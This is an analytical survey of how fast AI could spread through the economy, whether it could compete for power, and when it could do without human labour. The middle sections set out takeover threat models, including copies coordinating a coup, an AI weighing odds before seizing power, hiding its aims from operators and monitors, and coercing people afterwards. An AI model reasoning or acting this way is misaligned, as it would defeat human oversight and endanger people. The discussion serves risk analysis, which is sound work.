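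The model supports a long transition for the economy as a whole but not for office work. In one simulation, Kording and Marinescu let AI take over every intelligence task within five years. People stay necessary because the model assumes that machines cannot profitably replace them in physical production. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that wages would fall to zero if machines could replace all labour, though they think this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could raise the cost further. AI could also help people build more factories, which would raise the limit on physical production.

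### Ten years of deployment

Davidson guessed that aligned AI would take about ten years to go from use in 20% of economic tasks to use in more than 95%, which allows for most of these delays. His reasons were the ordinary lags in deployment, resistance from people who stand to lose, and reluctance to let AI make nearly all decisions, even with strong evidence that it is safe. He was not confident in the figure, and it is only a third of the time that electric motors took according to the S-shaped curve.

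He also gave an argument for a shorter period. Superhuman AI might remove the barriers itself, for example by honestly convincing regulators that wider use would cure diseases. Persuasion could quickly remove barriers that consist of doubt. But legislators who have been persuaded still have to pass a law, and researchers running a drug trial still have to wait to see how patients respond. People would also have good reason to distrust arguments from a system much more persuasive than they are, even if the arguments were sound.

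Davidson expected AI to go from handling a fifth of cognitive tasks to far exceeding human ability within about four years. If the ten years he estimated for deployment began at the same time, superhuman AI would exist for about the last six. Many people would still have jobs in those years, but more because of rules and habits than because their work was needed. Those rules and habits would have to withstand AI far more capable than any that existed when people made them.

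### A technology that can help install itself

AI can help a company reorganise to use it, whereas an electric motor could not draw up plans for a better factory. It can read the company's old files, write down its procedures, replace its software and train its staff. It could also propose every purchase for three months while the human buyer kept making the decisions, so that managers could compare its proposals with the buyer's choices. Firms that lack the money or expertise to reorganise would benefit most. Firms also need less new infrastructure for AI than they did for electricity, since they can rent it over an existing internet connection.

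This shortens the work of reorganising, but the company must still wait for results. It will notice a late delivery within weeks, but a batch of poor bearings may take three years to fail, and until then the company cannot know whether its AI bought well, however quickly it installed the system. The wearing out of steam-driven mills eventually helped electrification, because their owners had to replace them. Office procedures don't wear out, so a company can keep a bad one for ever.

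New firms could adopt AI faster than old ones because they have nothing to convert. Electrification brought the largest gains in newly built plants, and a new company run by AI could likewise start with procedures written for AI. It would also have less unwritten knowledge to recover, since it could record every decision from its first day. The length of the transition in its industry would then depend more on how fast new firms grow than on how fast old ones adapt. AI-run firms that start with 1% of a market would reach half of it in a little under ten years if their share grew by 50% a year, and in less than six if it doubled every year.

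Growth that fast is plausible for translation or bookkeeping, where a new firm needs little beyond computing power and customers. A new pump maker would also need a foundry, safety certificates and buyers willing to trust pumps with no service record. In courts, tax offices and air traffic control, the law usually gives the whole job to one organisation, so no new firm can enter and the existing organisation has to change.

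## Does AI that can compete for jobs soon become able to compete for power?

Suppose the pump company replaces its buyer with an AI system that reads contracts, bargains with suppliers and makes payments, and millions of other firms do the same with their own staff. People who expect a short transition think AI this capable would soon be strategically competitive too. Their reasoning has four premises:

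1. The skills that make AI worth employing, such as planning, persuasion, programming and research, also win contests for power.
2. Companies can copy AI workers in huge numbers, and the copies can act together.
3. Employment gives AI access to money, computers and confidential information.
4. Human institutions adapt too slowly to stop AI from turning these advantages into control.

The conclusion is only about ability. An AI system that could win a contest for power might not want to enter one. What it wants also affects its ability to win, though, because it affects whether copies of the system would act together.

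### Skills for work and skills for power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three kinds of conditions that AI must meet before it seeks power against people's wishes. It must be able to make plans, carry them out and understand what it could gain from power. It must care about results in the world over a period long enough to get power and then use it. And it must judge seeking power to be better than its best alternative, given everything it wants.

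A firm that wants AI to manage its growth for five years is asking for most of what the first two conditions describe, so Carlsmith expects developers to build AI that meets them or comes close. He is much less sure about the last condition. Many jobs also need little foresight. A system with ten minutes to finish some code would gain nothing from stealing computing power it had no time to use, and AI that handles one invoice at a time could replace most bookkeepers without having any use for power.

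Davidson pointed out that companies train AI to do valuable tasks and, except perhaps in the military, don't train it to take over the world. An AI can learn to program by practising on millions of problems that a computer marks automatically, but nobody can let it practise seizing power from thousands of governments. To seize power, it would have to combine skills it learned for other purposes, and researchers have measured several of those skills.

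### Persuasion, forecasting and hacking

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human trying to change their mind, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

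| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's extra effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. They later spent another eight hours training with the AI that had beaten them, but it was still 4.1 points ahead.

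AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the trained debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

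In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving.

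This is good evidence that a commercially useful skill can also be useful in politics. An effect that fades within months could still decide a vote held the same week. But each conversation had only one persuader, so the experiments don't show how well AI would persuade people when an opponent could reply with its own AI. Writing quickly also helps most with a large audience, and less with one person such as a general deciding whether to obey an order, who can take an evening to think and ask colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction has been tested only weakly so far, because giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little.

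AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared the ten best AI systems in its tournament with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, and the scores were close. In a separate summer comparison, on questions from May to August, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) treats as a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in the 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI. No AI had won it before.

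The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, notes that ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price for some questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. On those questions, a tie between AI and superforecasters doesn't show that either forecast better than the market.

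An AI system that forecasts only as well as the best people could still compare thousands of plans at little cost. But its opponents could do the same. Predicting car deliveries is also much easier than predicting how a cabinet would react to an unprecedented blackout.

Tests of cyber skill typically give a model software with known weaknesses and count how many it can exploit. The leading models now solve most of the tasks in some tests. A defender has to find every flaw because an attacker may need only one, but the defender can run the same AI on its own code before releasing it. Staying inside a system is harder than breaking in. To control a power grid for a month, for example, AI would have to keep its access while engineers changed passwords and unplugged machines.

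### Copies that act together

A single AI buyer that is slightly better than a human buyer is no more dangerous than an ambitious human in the same job, so the argument depends on there being millions of them. In a comment under his later review of the question, Kokotajlo described the danger as powerful AI systems deciding that the time has come to defect, forming a coalition and launching a coup. Copies of one system might do this more easily than human conspirators, since they may have the same goals and could reach the same decision without communicating.

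Copies are also easier to study because they are alike. If the pump company offers one copy a fake opportunity to steal and the copy takes it, every other firm using that system learns something about its own copies. A larger conspiracy is harder to hide. If each of 100 copies has an independent 1% chance of giving itself away, the chance of discovery is 63%. But if one trick fools every monitor, the copies will probably succeed or fail together, and the chance of discovery stays close to 1%. Firms that buy the same AI and the same monitoring software from the same supplier would lose most of the protection that comes from the large number of copies.

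Whether the copies would try to seize power depends on their chances of success. Carlsmith compares AI with an employee deciding whether to steal from her company. She weighs how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. Suppose an AI system values continuing its job at 10, a successful seizure of power at 100 and a failed one at −100. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth 0, which is less than the job, so the system keeps working. With a 60% chance, the attempt is worth 20, so the system tries to seize power.

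In that example, a small gain in ability changes the behaviour completely. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his published 2021 exchange with Christiano. He said that AI able to hide 95% of what its actions meant would wait, to avoid being caught by its operators, while AI able to hide everything would strike. Good behaviour at work is therefore weak evidence about what AI would do with better odds. Besides making a seizure of power harder, people can make the job worth more to the AI or make failure worse for it. In the example, the AI keeps working at 60% odds if it values its job at more than 20, or if it values failure at less than −125.

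### Access without command

An AI system that does a company's buying can spend the company's money because banks, suppliers and staff accept its instructions. If it sends a million dollars to an account nobody recognises, the bank may reverse the payment and the company can switch the system off. An AI system that steals money also has to find computers to run on and people willing to sell it electricity. Because other people can withdraw its access, the AI buyer has much less power than one might expect from the sums it handles.

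Access is more dangerous when AI uses it without alarming anyone. Kokotajlo imagines AI systems taking over the company that built or bought them, and the company then taking over the United States government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks rather than by fighting it. He thinks small groups often gain control of large ones. AI would not need its own army on this route, because officials would keep giving orders and soldiers would keep obeying them. The experiments on persuasion are most relevant here, although the government would also hear from rival companies with their own persuasive AI.

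An AI competing for power has to deal with many institutions, whereas to get a job it only has to be better than one other candidate. If it has a 90% chance of beating each of ten independent opponents, its chance of beating all ten is about 35%. That chance would be lower if the opponents shared information. It might be higher if they were divided, because the AI could win some of them over first and use their resources against the rest.

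Carlsmith calls a world "globally vulnerable" if people remain in charge only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because efforts to restrain them keep working. A world can be vulnerable in this way without any single dominant system. He thinks people can perhaps avoid creating one AI that could easily take over the world, but that global vulnerability will be much harder to avoid if development continues. Every firm that gives AI control of its payments and computers adds a little to this vulnerability, even if each system could achieve almost nothing alone.

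The main reason to doubt that institutions will fall behind is that defenders can use AI too. An AI-assisted security team can patch a server within hours, without waiting for a new law. But AI helps less when people already know what to do and don't do it. Yudkowsky noted in 2021 that once rich countries had their Covid vaccines, governments made no great effort to build more vaccine factories. Those governments already knew that more factories would have saved lives.

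### Can a lead of months be decisive?

Falling slightly behind might be fatal if the world changes fast enough. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain the ability to take over the world even if change was gradual. He started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

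Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo ratings of chess, in which a 400-point lead gives about a 90% chance of winning. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points ahead of the whole world of 30 years before. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. So a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world. If everything happens 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough, and at 100 times the speed, less than four months.

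Kokotajlo argued that a company could build such a lead without doing more research than everyone else combined, by using the ideas that others published and keeping its own secret. Anthropic practiced this kind of secrecy on a small scale when it removed evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping its rivals. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up far less than research, because they depend on people. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. A secretive company could live on investors' money for several years, as DeepMind had done. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that some project would be able to take over.

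#### The flaw

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage"), Kokotajlo wrote that one of his key arguments was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose a company's rivals discover 100 ideas a year and the company has 300 that they lack, which puts it three years ahead. If everybody starts working ten times as fast, the rivals can discover those 300 ideas in under four months, and the company needs 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo correctly reduced the lead needed for victory from 30 years to three, but assumed that an existing three-year lead would last. In this example, the company has a tenth of the lead it needs both before and after the acceleration.

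He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The same is true of the projects if each relies only on its own ideas. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas are public, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in time becomes much smaller. Keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

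Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of a few months to three years would be decisive if a project could keep it. He thought one company might keep such a lead if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also thought a decisive lead was probably more likely now than in the past, because spying and leaks would not keep up with technology.

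#### Christiano's reply

Christiano had objected to the original argument on economic grounds. A company that keeps its technology to itself gives up income it could spend on research, so it has less money than its competitors and soon fewer ideas. Because the whole economy would be speeding up, a secretive project could not rely on its existing wealth for long. To own more computing power than everyone else combined, it would already have to account for a large share of the world's spending. Christiano said such a project would be more like a coalition of states.

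However, an AI project can stay secret and still have income. Another reader pointed out that an AI company could sell the use of its system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax a booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, which would then grow as fast as everyone else's business.

They largely agreed about states. Christiano thought a major power might well pull ahead in technology and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. So his reply is strongest against the idea that one company could defeat the world by itself, and weaker if the company's AI can capture a powerful state.

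### Decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines when a temporary lead in AI grows instead of fading. A *decisive economic advantage* is a lead that reinforces itself until a rival can no longer restore the balance in any useful length of time. It is economic, unlike a decisive strategic advantage, and Sytsma stresses that it doesn't mean the leader can compel others by force.

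His model has two competing blocs. If there is enough hardware and the initial head start has ended, two equations describe the core of it:

change in T = aT + bD

change in D = cT + dD

T is the leader's lead in AI quality, and D is its lead in how widely its economy uses AI. The number *a* is negative if T would fade by itself as the rival catches up, and *d* is negative if D would. The number *b* measures how much wider use improves the technology, and *c* measures how much better technology widens its use. When *a* and *d* are both negative, the leads grow only if *bc* is greater than *ad*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *d* are −0.2 and *b* and *c* are 0.9, so *bc* is 0.81 and *ad* is 0.04. A small lead then grows without limit, even though T and D would each fade at about 20% a year alone.

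Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, giving one bloc a head start of between three months and two years. The blocs moved back towards equality in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times its rival's. A longer head start made a gap this large somewhat more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of simulations with such a gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one.

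These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, which assumes that better AI directly speeds up further progress in about five eighths of the simulations. Those simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, while the roughly 1,500 others produced only 82. The results therefore depend mainly on whether better AI speeds up AI research, which is also the main dispute about a short transition.

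Whether a late response can work also depends on whether progress feeds on itself. Sytsma tested a policy in which the weaker bloc starts restricting the leader's access to hardware and slowing its research once the leader is five times richer. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where progress did not feed on itself, but in only 12% of cases where it did.

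The model shows how economic success could lead to strategic strength without any special talent for conflict. If the leading bloc has a hundred times its rival's income and invests a tenth of it in hardware, it spends ten times the rival's entire income on hardware every year. It could outspend the rival on almost anything, including weapons. Both blocs keep control of their AI, so the model cannot show how AI would fare against people. Whether AI or people have the leader's power depends on who decides how to use its wealth. If the owners can still overrule their AI, its economic success makes them powerful.

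### Strategic skills first

AI could also become able to contest power before it is good at most jobs. A reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 article imagined a narrow system that is brilliant at choosing targets in a nuclear war and can do nothing else. Many companies might be able to build it, but only a country with a large nuclear arsenal could use it. Using strategic skill often requires an asset that few people have, so AI without ordinary jobs would usually depend on somebody powerful for access. A government afraid of its rivals might grant that access on purpose.

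Yudkowsky doubts that the systems just before a dangerous one would have had nearly as much effect on the world. AlphaFold was impressive at predicting the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value. These examples show that small technical differences can have large effects, but Amazon's success was commercial, and neither example shows that the large effect would come in war or politics before it came in business.

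In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar argue that the risk depends partly on the order in which AI overtakes people in different domains. They compare paths where AI takes over coordination before AI research with a path where it takes over research first. If AI can help governments and companies reach and enforce agreements early, the defenders in a later contest will probably be better organised. If research comes first, much more capable AI could arrive while governments and companies are still negotiating at human speed.

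In 2023, Davidson estimated the probability of one version of the reverse order. He gave about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would exist before AI added $3 trillion a year to the world economy, not counting its work in AI research. This could happen because AI might go from being able to add that much to being able to disempower humanity within a few years, firms might be slow to use it, and laboratories might keep their best systems for their own research. Davidson considered the 15% figure one of his least reliable estimates.

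His main reason for not going higher was that AI would need to automate only about 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by value, to add $3 trillion a year, but he expected it to be able to do more than 60%, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. He also expected people to try hard to make money from AI and to prevent it from taking over. Finally, he thought AI was unlikely to be able to do all cognitive work by 2030, though weaker AI might already be adding $3 trillion a year by then.

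The 6% figure is for work that firms have given to AI, while the 60% figure is for work that AI could do, so the gap between them is less reassuring than it looks. If firms adopt AI as slowly as factories adopted electric motors, AI could pass 60% while its economic contribution was still small. The argument from 2030 is also weaker now that many forecasters expect such AI sooner. Both points are reasons to put the chance above 15%, but they don't establish how far above.

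Even if the $3 trillion comes first, the warning might be short. If the capability takeoff lasted three years, Davidson's median, and ran at an even pace, AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 60% in a year and a half, and to 85% in just under two and a half years. A government that waited for AI to transform the economy before preparing for a contest with it could have less than one term in office to prepare.

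## When AI could do without human labour

AI systems that won a contest for control would still depend on people if people ran the power stations. In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone because it marks the end of that dependence. A self-sufficient AI population could carry on even if every human suddenly died.

To keep running without human labour, an AI would need robots to repair and eventually replace its power plants, its chips and the buildings that house them. At first, it might be able to run more copies of itself on existing hardware by making its software more efficient, but those gains would run out. To expand further, its robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines. They would also have to build data centres, power stations and more robots. As good deposits and easy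 sources of power ran out, the AI would have to invent substitutes, while coping with its own pollution and preparing for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

AI that killed everyone before it could do without human labour would soon lose its electricity. So AI that wants to survive, and judges its own position correctly, has a reason to keep people alive until then. Ruling people requires much less capability than replacing their labour. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep firm control while people still did key physical work, manipulating or coercing them into building what it lacked.

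Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If people still did all the maintenance at power stations, even very capable AI might not have enough robots ready to take over if everyone suddenly died. Cotra expects delays in handing work over to AI to last no more than a couple of years in the AI industry, which is lightly regulated and eager to automate itself. She also expects a confusing period in which a few people still do odd jobs and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them.

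### Ten years or fifty

Cotra later debated the date with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), published in the magazine Asterisk. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

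Lee reasons from his reporting on Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. Six years earlier, he had watched them carry lunches around a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed any major technical breakthrough, and suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profits held them back. He doesn't think anyone is close to a prototype robot with all the physical abilities of a person. Once somebody has one, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable copies.

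Cotra agrees that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but she suspects their software is a bigger problem than their bodies. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. The human hand has many touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, gives reasons to side with Cotra. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have no sense of touch. A crude hand can evidently do a lot under intelligent control. However, people mostly used the remote machines where nobody could safely go, so the machines were worth having even if they were slow and expensive.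 A robot in an ordinary factory has to compete with human workers on speed and cost.

Even a robot with perfect hands would be of little use if it broke every week. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. Durability especially matters for self-sufficiency because robots would have to do the repairs. If each robot needed more hours of repair work than it could do, a population of them could not even maintain itself.

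Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production has begun, but he doubts that anyone can predict when robots will be reliable enough to mass-produce. Ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and forecasting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard. Humanoid robots also compete with simpler machines. A robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task more cheaply if a person brings it the parts, so he expects people and robots to remain complements for a long time.

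Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, since chip factories cannot keep up with demand for AI chips and automating them would pay well. AI may also become good at working out what it doesn't know by reading and by trial and error.

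Lee is not sure automation would be so profitable. He suspects that chip makers have already automated most of the routine work and that people mainly fix machines when they fail. The profit motive for automating is even weaker at the thousands of obscure suppliers, including whoever makes the bearings for the pump company. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn those jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing.

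AI might not need humanoid robots to become self-sufficient. Cotra suggests that AI far more capable than people could direct laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee argues that matching the human body might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Human fingers heal, for example, and engineers who can build aircraft are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch. Cotra and Lee disagree about how fast superintelligent AI could invent something radically new, so progress in today's robots cannot settle the question.

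### Robots in 2026

Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how well they work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in the first half of the year at more than 22,000. Another research firm counted about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). But the head of a Chinese industry body said China alone had shipped more than 40,000, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

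The sources disagree just as much about what the robots are used for. Counterpoint put over 60% in entertainment, data collection and research, and 13%, or about 3,000 robots, in manufacturing. IDC (2026) put more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. The firm that WAM cites put over 70% in industrial and commercial use, which might include robots hired for shows.

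Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a low base. Customers installed about 16,000 in 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026), and Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 in 2026. If output kept tripling every year, the total ever made would pass 100 million, the bottom of Lee's range, in 2033. The firm cited by WAM forecasts that annual output will rise from about 60,000 in 2026 to half a million in 2030, or roughly 70% a year. At that rate the total would pass 100 million in 2039. The earlier date is within Cotra's ten years, and both are well before Lee's median. But both calculations ignore robots wearing out, and they include robots used mostly for dancing, which would not keep a power station running.

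Humanoid robots still do simple factory jobs slowly. At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, Kuavo robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. The robots succeed more than 98% of the time. At this speed, a robot that never stopped would load about 2,300 parts a day, compared with about 1,900 for a worker in an eight-hour shift. But with a 2% failure rate, somebody would have to sort out about 46 failures a day. The robots had also run for only about 1,000 hours after a year in the factory. The article predicts that humanoids will need at least another eight years before they can do skilled work in car making, such as welding, painting and assembling wiring.

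At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a Figure 02 robot loaded 90,000 metal parts over 11 months but did no other job. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, nobody has published evidence that humanoids pay for themselves on a production line. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that a newer model, Figure 03, began a harder task at the BMW plant in June 2026, taking unsorted parts from large containers and arranging them on trolleys. It also reports that Samsung plans to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030.

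Figure's tests in homes support Cotra's view that software has been the main limit. Its robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that training on the company's data on human behaviour raised the robots' success rate from 9% to 56%, though they still failed in almost half the trials.

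Tesla has had trouble with both the software and the hardware of its Optimus robots. By September 2026 it was building several hundred a week, but their hands broke and their AI could not generalise, according to a report described in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). A month later, Tesla aimed to deliver the first robots to customers in late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). The company has sized its production line for a million robots a year and plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to produce training data, according to *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* (Teslarati). If a lack of training data is the main obstacle, Tesla could overcome it fairly quickly, but more data won't stop the hands from breaking.

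### How few people would be enough?

AI could need very few people long before it can do without human labour entirely. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions from AI. Lee thought such a society would need tens of millions of people, but that it would be possible a decade or more before AI was fully self-sufficient. He hoped people would refuse to take part.

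Cotra said she meant millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee still disagreed, because the gaps are all over the world. Someone has to climb the telephone pole, crawl under the floor to connect the cable, and be at the mine in Chile when its machines need a person. Even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine, the mine might still need somebody on site all the time, so the number of people would fall much less than the amount of human work.

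Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If it needed ten million, and that number fell in proportion to the work left for humans, robots would have to do 99.99% of the work before a thousand people were enough. At 99%, AI would still need 100,000. She wants researchers to map the whole chain of production and track how many people AI needs, because once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could sustain AI after a takeover.

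Lee would pay most attention to humanoid robots. If other kinds of robots improved rapidly but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would count any automation that reduced the number of people AI needs. Her measure is better for judging the risk of takeover, since AI that needs only a few hundred people is dangerous whatever its robots look like. Lee's is more useful for judging when AI will need nobody.

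### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also starts with workers who follow instructions from AI. It describes how AI could speed up physical production in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A fitter at the pump company might wear a camera while AI tells her which bolt to loosen next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such advice could make workers about twice as productive and that better planning could make firms about three times as productive. Former office staff could also double the number of manual workers by moving into those jobs. Multiplying these gains gives a factor of 12, which they round to 10. That may be too high. The best firms are probably more productive partly because they have better workers, so multiplying the worker and firm gains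 would count some of that advantage twice.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build the factories that make more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar think it could take about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. One of their calculations starts from American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced value worth about half of their physical capital. At that rate, manufacturers could reproduce their capital in roughly two years, and better management by AI might cut the time to a year or less. The other calculation assumes that a $100,000 robot does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. The added costs of building new factories, and of building them quickly, raise this estimate to about a year.

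Production would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number of robots would double infinitely many times within six years, so physical limits would stop the acceleration before then.

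In the third stage, very small machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar infer that machines able to rebuild a whole economy might eventually double in days or weeks. The biological route Cotra describes would reach this stage without mass production of humanoids.

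They expect this to start later and go more slowly than the growth in AI's intelligence. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system straight away, but would need years to build millions of robots. There is also much less data about physical work. AI could therefore be far better than people at thinking while still relying on them for physical work.

### How fast could an automated economy double?

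Binder tried to put firmer numbers on the second stage in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026. He used the US government's *input-output tables*, which record what every industry buys from every other, and companion tables of each industry's equipment and buildings. He assumed that robots and AI replace all human labour but that production otherwise uses the methods of 2017.

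Suppose an economy makes only one product, machines. In a year, 100 machines make 80 more, but 15 of those go into production as parts and five replace machines that have worn out. The other 60 add to the stock, so it grows at a rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months. For several hundred industries, the calculation becomes:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is what production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. The highest possible *g* is called the von Neumann growth rate. Reaching it requires a mix of industries with much more machinery, metal and construction than the United States has now.

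The table turns Binder's growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 16 | 12 |
| New equipment and buildings take time to start work | 18 | 14 |
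| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 |

Replacing workers with robots costs little. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost all the time. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in about two years with factories running as they do now.

Using older production methods also lowers the estimate. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder leaves out offices and other costs that exist only because firms employ people. He also allows cheaper, less durable equipment and some older production methods. A 1947 steel mill with 50 workers could be preferable to a 2017 mill with five, because it needed less equipment per ton and robots would make the extra labour cheap. With these changes, he gets doubling times of four to eight months.

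### What could make the estimates too high

The calculation assumes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how long today's economy would take to reach that mix. Energy production, the slowest of the essential industries to expand, would take about four or five years to double. If half of output went into investment and new equipment took six months to start work, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the next 2.3. If factories ran day and night and new equipment started work immediately, there would be more than 20 million robots in the model after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

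Delays do more damage at high speeds. If machines could multiply at rate *r* without any delay, but each new one takes *T* years to start work, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

g = r × e^(−gT)

A six-month construction delay lengthens a doubling time of ten months to 14 and one of four months to seven, which is a larger proportional increase. Better methods therefore bring less and less benefit unless construction also becomes faster.

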